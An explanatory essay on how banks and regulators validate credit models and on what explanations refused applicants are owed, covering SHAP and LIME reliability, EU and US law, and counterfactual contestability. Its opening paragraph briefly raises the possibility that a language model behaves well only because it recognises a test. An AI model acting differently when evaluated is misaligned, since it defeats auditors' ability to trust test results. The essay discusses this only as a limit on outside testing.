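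Safety teams at language-model companies resemble developers in that they can often retrain the model, and validators in that they audit it before release. At companies such as Anthropic, these audits include evidence from the model's internal activations. If the weights are secret, a government tester can use such evidence only if the company grants white-box access or runs the tools for the tester. Otherwise the tester has to rely on prompts and outputs, and can't tell from these whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

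### The rules for validating a credit model

Banks have the most developed system for having models examined by people other than their developers. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for this system on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three main parts of validation: examining whether the design is sound, comparing predictions with outcomes, and monitoring the model in use. Explanations are part of examining the design, where the regulators suggest "interpretability measures", or comparison with other models, when checking the underlying theory is less practical.

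The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers the loan model but not a language model that answers customers' questions. The regulators leave banks to work out suitable controls for those systems from their general risk practices.

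*Model Risk Management* (2026), in the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The consultancy CRA still described that request as planned on 9 July 2026, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

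Britain has kept a single set of principles, SS1/23, for all types of model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats explainability as a key factor in judging how complex a model is. In April 2026 Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank, told the finance minister in a letter published by RegAlert that most firms at their recent meetings saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice.

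*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking and insurance regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for both banks and insurers. It separates the people who develop a model from those who review it, approve it and use it, although the model's owner may also be its developer or user. OSFI expects institutions to consider explainability during design, review and deployment. How much explainability they need depends on the model's purpose, its autonomy, legal requirements and its possible effect on customers. Institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI says it added some for each of these stages.

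### A bank's validation, step by step

Suppose the bank wants to replace its loan model with 400 decision trees that use 60 features. Under the Canadian guideline, the model's owner would first write down its purpose and how explainable it has to be. The bank might require that a loan officer can trace every refusal to facts in the application, which could rule out the new model before anyone computes a SHAP value. The PRA likewise suggests, in slides for a meeting with banks (*Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025), that a simpler technique may be more appropriate where a complex one performs only slightly better.

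The bank then rates the model's risk, which determines how thoroughly the model checker reviews it. A model that decides who gets credit would probably be rated high-risk. The ratings are not always reliable. The PRA found that some banks' records listed certain AI models as low in complexity, even though the banks' policies treated every AI model as at least moderately complex.

#### Examining the design

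The checker now has to find out whether the model relies on sensible evidence. The developers supply a SHAP ranking that puts existing debt first. According to the PRA, British banks commonly use SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. But the PRA warns that these methods are "likely to mislead" about which features matter and how a model behaves, because real features are usually correlated.

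The warning is based on an experiment in *Explainability in machine learning* by Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two of the Bank of England's own model reviewers. They created datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in some datasets and mildly correlated in others, with a median correlation of about 0.20. The reviewers trained four types of model and compared each explanation method's ranking of the features with the true weights, repeating the procedure 500 times.

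The rankings were almost perfect when features were independent, but with correlated features the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. Features among the true top three sometimes ranked outside the top ten.

However, the experiment compares explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what the trained models used. In an example run in the PRA's slides, each of the four explanation methods included at least eight of the true top ten features in its own top ten for linear regression. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, all four methods ranked the same feature third, although its true rank was 35th. The forest had probably learned to use this feature as a stand-in for others correlated with it. If so, the explanations described the forest correctly, and the mistake would be to read them as describing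 the process that generated the data.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using attributions to find out what causes default, but weaker evidence for the PRA's broader claim that they mislead about the model's behaviour. The checker needs to know both whether the loan model uses a stand-in and whether that stand-in will keep working when conditions change.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting attributions for groups of related features. Suppose one version of the model gives an applicant −0.02 for the loan amount and −0.15 for the monthly repayment, and a retrained version gives −0.14 and −0.03. The reason for the refusal seems to change when the two features are reported separately, but their combined attribution, for the size of the loan, is −0.17 both times. With many correlated features, though, it can be hard to decide what the groups should be.

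They also recommend testing how the output responds to structured changes in the input. Banks already do something similar when they check whether small changes to an application cause unexpectedly large changes in the score. A structured test could raise the loan amount and the repayment together, because raising only one would create an application that makes no sense.

People who approve a new model have a more familiar starting point if they can compare it with the old one. Jung and Bracke (2019) compared a complex model of mortgage risk with a simpler one by averaging the explanations of thousands of individual cases. The two models had similar main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. A checker should look at those exceptions first, although the models could still treat a small group differently even where the averages are similar.

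#### Outcomes, approval and monitoring

Next the checker compares predictions with results. Suppose the model predicted that 8% of 1,000 approved borrowers would default, and 12% did. If the defaults were independent, the standard error would be about 0.9 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. The checker can see that the model was too optimistic without using an explanation method.

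The bank can't find every error from outcomes, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly refuses seasonal workers, they won't appear in the results. Examining the design therefore matters more for refusals than for approvals, since the checker has little other evidence. The bank could get direct evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

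The checker's report goes to a committee or manager authorized to approve the model. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if the institution has measures to compensate for them or can justify accepting them. The committee might approve the new model on condition that every seasonal worker's application goes to a loan officer. Before launch, the bank would also decide which staff get which explanations.

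After launch, the bank monitors the model. One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it could measure how far each feature had drifted but wanted to combine this with how much the feature affected the model. Even roughly correct attributions help staff decide which of 60 drifting features to investigate first. The PRA warns that checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that update themselves, and suggests having a replacement model ready and, in extreme cases, a way to switch the model off.

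When the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk from 10 British banks and building societies, the discussion confirmed gaps in their lists of models, their monitoring and their validation. In the 2026 survey reported by DIGIT, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

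### Who gains when others accept an explanation

The people who supply an explanation often benefit if others accept it. For example, a bank's developers want approval for their lending model, and they usually choose the explanation method, the baseline and the example cases. Changing the baseline can make an applicant's debt appear to contribute nothing to a refusal, and a checker looking for errors in the calculation would find none. The check is safer if the checker chooses the method, baseline and cases before seeing any results, then computes the explanations independently.

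The American regulators acknowledge that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. They call for "effective challenge" by reviewers with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. The last condition is easy to neglect, but a reviewer who can identify a fault and can't delay the launch adds little protection.

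Validators also face pressure to work faster. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI at British firms, prompting calls for updated supervisory expectations. Some of those delays may be unnecessary, but a bank in a hurry has a reason to accept a reassuring chart instead of running a slow test.

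The conflict is sharper when the model comes from an outside supplier, which wants to sell the model and may keep its code and data secret. The 81% of British firms that relied mainly on suppliers' assurances were exposed to this conflict. American regulators expect banks to validate suppliers' models anyway. Even with black-box access, a checker can run altered applications and compare predictions with outcomes, so a bank may gain more from a contract that lets it test the model freely than from the supplier's explanations.

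A bank has a similar interest when it reports to its supervisor. Explainability affects how complex the PRA considers a model, so a bank can use SHAP charts to argue that a model is simple enough for lighter scrutiny, even though the charts don't make it any simpler. A supervisor who sees only the bank's summary can't tell whether anyone tested what the charts suggest, so records of those tests are more useful than the charts.

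Language-model companies often build both the model and the tools that explain it, and carry out the assessment that supports its release. Their findings can still be true. The CHIVE study, for instance, which Anthropic's researchers helped to produce, reported unfavourable results for one of the company's own tools. But outsiders can't repeat an internal analysis of a model whose weights are secret, and the company decides which results to publish.

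## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A refused loan applicant can't run the bank's model, inspect its records or choose the explanation method, so what they learn depends on what the bank volunteers and what the law requires it to disclose. The leading European Union case on those requirements arose after a customer was refused a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

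The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer identified as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that produced the assessment, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, the opposite of the result the operator had acted on.

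The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain more, and the agency appealed, citing trade secrets. A federal court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court. That court's expert thought CK needed at least the data about her, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

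The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In February 2025 the Court ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company has to explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

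The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. Equal weighting was easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. If it did not, the Court said, the agency must explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK may have no way to check a new explanation herself.

The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, though it does not require them. Such an explanation is still more specific than what some national courts had accepted. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeals court required only the weights that a system gives each factor across all cases. Those weights can mislead an individual, because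 income may matter most on average while credit history decides that person's case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Górski notes that US courts, by contrast, accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, where the decision had a separate rationale.

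### Which laws require an explanation

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that this includes an outside agency's score if the lender draws strongly on it. Other laws cover more decisions or require different information.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Date |
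|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, human intervention and a chance to contest | Since May 2018 |
| EU consumer credit directive | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and a chance to respond | Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026 |
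| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk AI systems that significantly affect someone | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | Since the 1970s |

The AI Act date is uncertain because the EU amended the law in 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the listed high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Credit scoring is on that list. Article 86 depends on the same list, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

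Górski argues that Article 86 won't help credit applicants, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and the consumer credit directive does. This seems right for most consumer loans, although Article 86 could still matter if it turns out to require something the directive doesn't.

When American lenders refuse credit, they send an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on the rules doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For scoring systems, it allows the lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. Two lenders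 with the same model could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars warning that using a complex model did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It withdrew them in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and its regulation, which remain in force. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal to a person where feasible. Legislators have since changed the law, including its start date.

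### Why recourse and contestation need different information

The refused applicant in the two-feature loan model scores 0.20, and a counterfactual shows that the model would approve the same application with low debt. This is useful for recourse because the applicant can pay off the debt and apply again, although the plan fails if the bank changes its model in the meantime. In a model with more features, paying off the debt might also use up savings that count in the applicant's favour.

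Suppose the applicant believes the refusal was a mistake and they would have repaid the loan. The counterfactual describes how the model would treat a different application, but it doesn't show whether 0.20 was a fair estimate for this one. If the applicant accepts the counterfactual as the answer, they also accept the refusal and take on the work of changing their circumstances.

A counterfactual explanation can expose a mistake in the data behind a decision, but this depends on luck. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a bank that refuses a woman a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She can spot the error if the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, because hers already is, but not if the explanation is about some other feature. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could more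 simply and reliably show applicants its data and ask whether it is correct.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the difference precise by comparing three decisions. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's true features $x$, and let $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})$ be the model's estimate from the features $\tilde{x}$ in the bank's records. With a cut-off of $\tau$, the decisions are

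$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = \mathbf{1}[p(x) > \tau], \qquad \hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau].$$

The first is what the bank would decide if it could see the future, the second is the best decision it could make from correct features, and the third is what it actually decides. This gives four levels of error, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence |
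|---|---|---|
| Normative | The bank misjudged whether this person would repay | Relevant evidence that the model ignored |
| Epistemic | The bank's decision is not the one this person's true features justify | Wrong feature values, or predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar applicant | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
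| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar applicant | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues describe a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. In LIME's explanation, too, asking for more improved the applicant's chances. Most people would conclude that something is wrong, and they would probably be right, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

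They construct a simple example in which this happens. The true chance of repayment equals a single feature $x$, which runs from 0 to 1, so the bank should approve anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is $2x$ below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ from 0.5 upwards, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused, while someone at 0.26 would be approved. The two are so similar that they should get the same decision, so the model is wrong about one of them. Its mistake is to approve the person at 0.26, who has only a 26% chance of repaying. The refused applicant has found a real error, but it gives the bank no reason to reverse the refusal.

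These results assume that the person's intuition is correct, and it may not be. For example, a bank can justifiably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only one of them is legally an adult. If the intuition is wrong, the conflict doesn't show an error anywhere.

### Three grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that concern the applicant's own case. One is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 70 of them refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If approval is the correct decision, 70% of the models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30% are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

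$$\Pr(\hat{d} \neq d) \geq \min\bigl\{\Pr(\hat{d} = 1),\; \Pr(\hat{d} = 0)\bigr\}.$$

They recommend telling applicants about such disagreement, based on models that the bank chooses without considering the applicant's case. This would show that the outcome depended partly on luck, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the bound doesn't identify the correct decision and most of the models in this example refused. The split is a good reason for a person to review the application, but not by itself a reason to approve it.

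Wrong feature values are a much stronger ground for contesting a decision. If the bank's records show high debt but the applicant can prove that they have paid it off, correcting the records raises the model's score from 0.20 to 0.60. To maintain the refusal, the bank would then have to argue against the model it relies on. The applicant has to see the recorded data to find such an error, and has to know how correcting it would change the score. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

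The remaining ground is relevant evidence that the model doesn't use. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants with low incomes and high debts would repay. Fifteen of the 100 have a signed contract for a better job, and 12 of those would repay. If the bank ignores the contracts and refuses everyone, it is wrong about 20 people. If it approves only the 15 with contracts, three default and it still refuses eight people who would have repaid, so it is wrong about 11.

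Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that using extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the estimates are the best possible. They count both kinds of mistake equally, which fits a cut-off of 0.5. A bank with a higher cut-off would have to give defaults more weight for the result to hold.

The bank rarely has a model that includes the new evidence, so someone has to judge how much a job contract matters. The applicant also chooses what to submit and will leave out anything unfavourable. Contesting a decision on this ground is therefore closer to negotiating than to correcting a record. It could still help the seasonal workers whom the model misjudges, if they can show that their income recovers every spring.

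Freiesleben and colleagues say people arguably have a legal right to this evidence under the GDPR, which lets them express their point of view and contest an automated decision. The case is strongest for seeing one's own data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union treated as part of the ordinary right of access. The Court's remark about varying the data gives some support to a right to test altered inputs. Its judgment does not support a right to learn how other models would have decided, and that part of the argument relies mainly on a non-binding recital about minimising errors.

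### Enough to reopen a case

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for a successful challenge. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to justify reversing the decision. By this standard, the applicant who would have done better by asking for a larger loan might deserve a review. But most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a bank that reopened every case with an error nearby might have to reopen nearly all of them.

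Counterfactuals are most powerful for challenging discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If the model would have approved the same application from someone of another race, the refusal depended on something the bank may not use, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that they would repay. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if a smaller change, such as slightly higher income, would also have reversed the decision.

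Despite this, they are pessimistic about sending each person one counterfactual. The bank chooses which one to send and has little reason to pick one that invites a complaint. Checking for discrimination may also require many counterfactuals, because a model might still refuse an applicant if only their race or only their sex were changed, but approve them if both were. With ten yes/no features of this kind, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

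A counterfactual can also show someone which overlooked evidence to present when challenging a prediction. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that it would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model's link between veganism and fatigue, though reasonable in general, is therefore probably wrong for him. To make this argument, however, he has to understand how diet, iron and fatigue are related.

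Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactual queries, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the model. The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar, so they disagree with Huang and Grote more about how much an odd explanation proves than about the remedy.

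### Scoring methods against Article 86

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to match explanation methods to legal duties. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations of individual decisions that are faithful, robust and short. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on detailed versions of these properties, gave partly required properties less weight, and averaged the results on a scale up to 1. Their ratings and formula give the following scores for four of the methods, including DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals.

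| Method | Faithful | Robust | Short | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These numbers are opinions rather than measurements. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after consulting the literature. SHAP received full marks for faithfulness, although its values depend on the baseline and on how it treats correlated features. If its two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, it would fall just behind anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't test changes to the ratings.

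They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. A more basic problem is that none of the criteria measures whether the explanation helps someone contest a decision, even though they describe this as part of Article 86's purpose. For example, an applicant could receive a perfectly computed SHAP value for a debt they don't owe. The ranking may still help an engineer choose a method.

### Giving reasons instead of attributions

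Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to send to consumers. Developers need to know how a system reached its result, but a person affected by the decision needs a justification: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the outcome. We expect this of judges, whose rulings give legal reasons rather than a record of their brain activity. Górski cites studies in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of explanation methods, and thinks such output probably leaves consumers with a right they can't use.

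A letter to the refused applicant could explain the decision technically, by saying that debt contributed −0.175 to the score. It could instead justify the decision, by saying that the bank's records show an unpaid debt of $20,000, that its policy limits lending to people with that much debt on a low income, and that such borrowers have often defaulted. The justification would let the applicant dispute the debt, or argue that the policy shouldn't apply to someone who is about to start a better job.

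But a bank could write an equally sensible letter if the refusal had depended on the version number of the application form. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, supported by explicit rules because the models sometimes invent facts. That would make it even easier to produce reasons that are plausible but not faithful, whereas the GDPR requires the explanation to describe what the company actually did. Before sending the letter, the bank should at least run the application again with the debt removed. If the model still rejects it, the letter needs to give the other reasons too.
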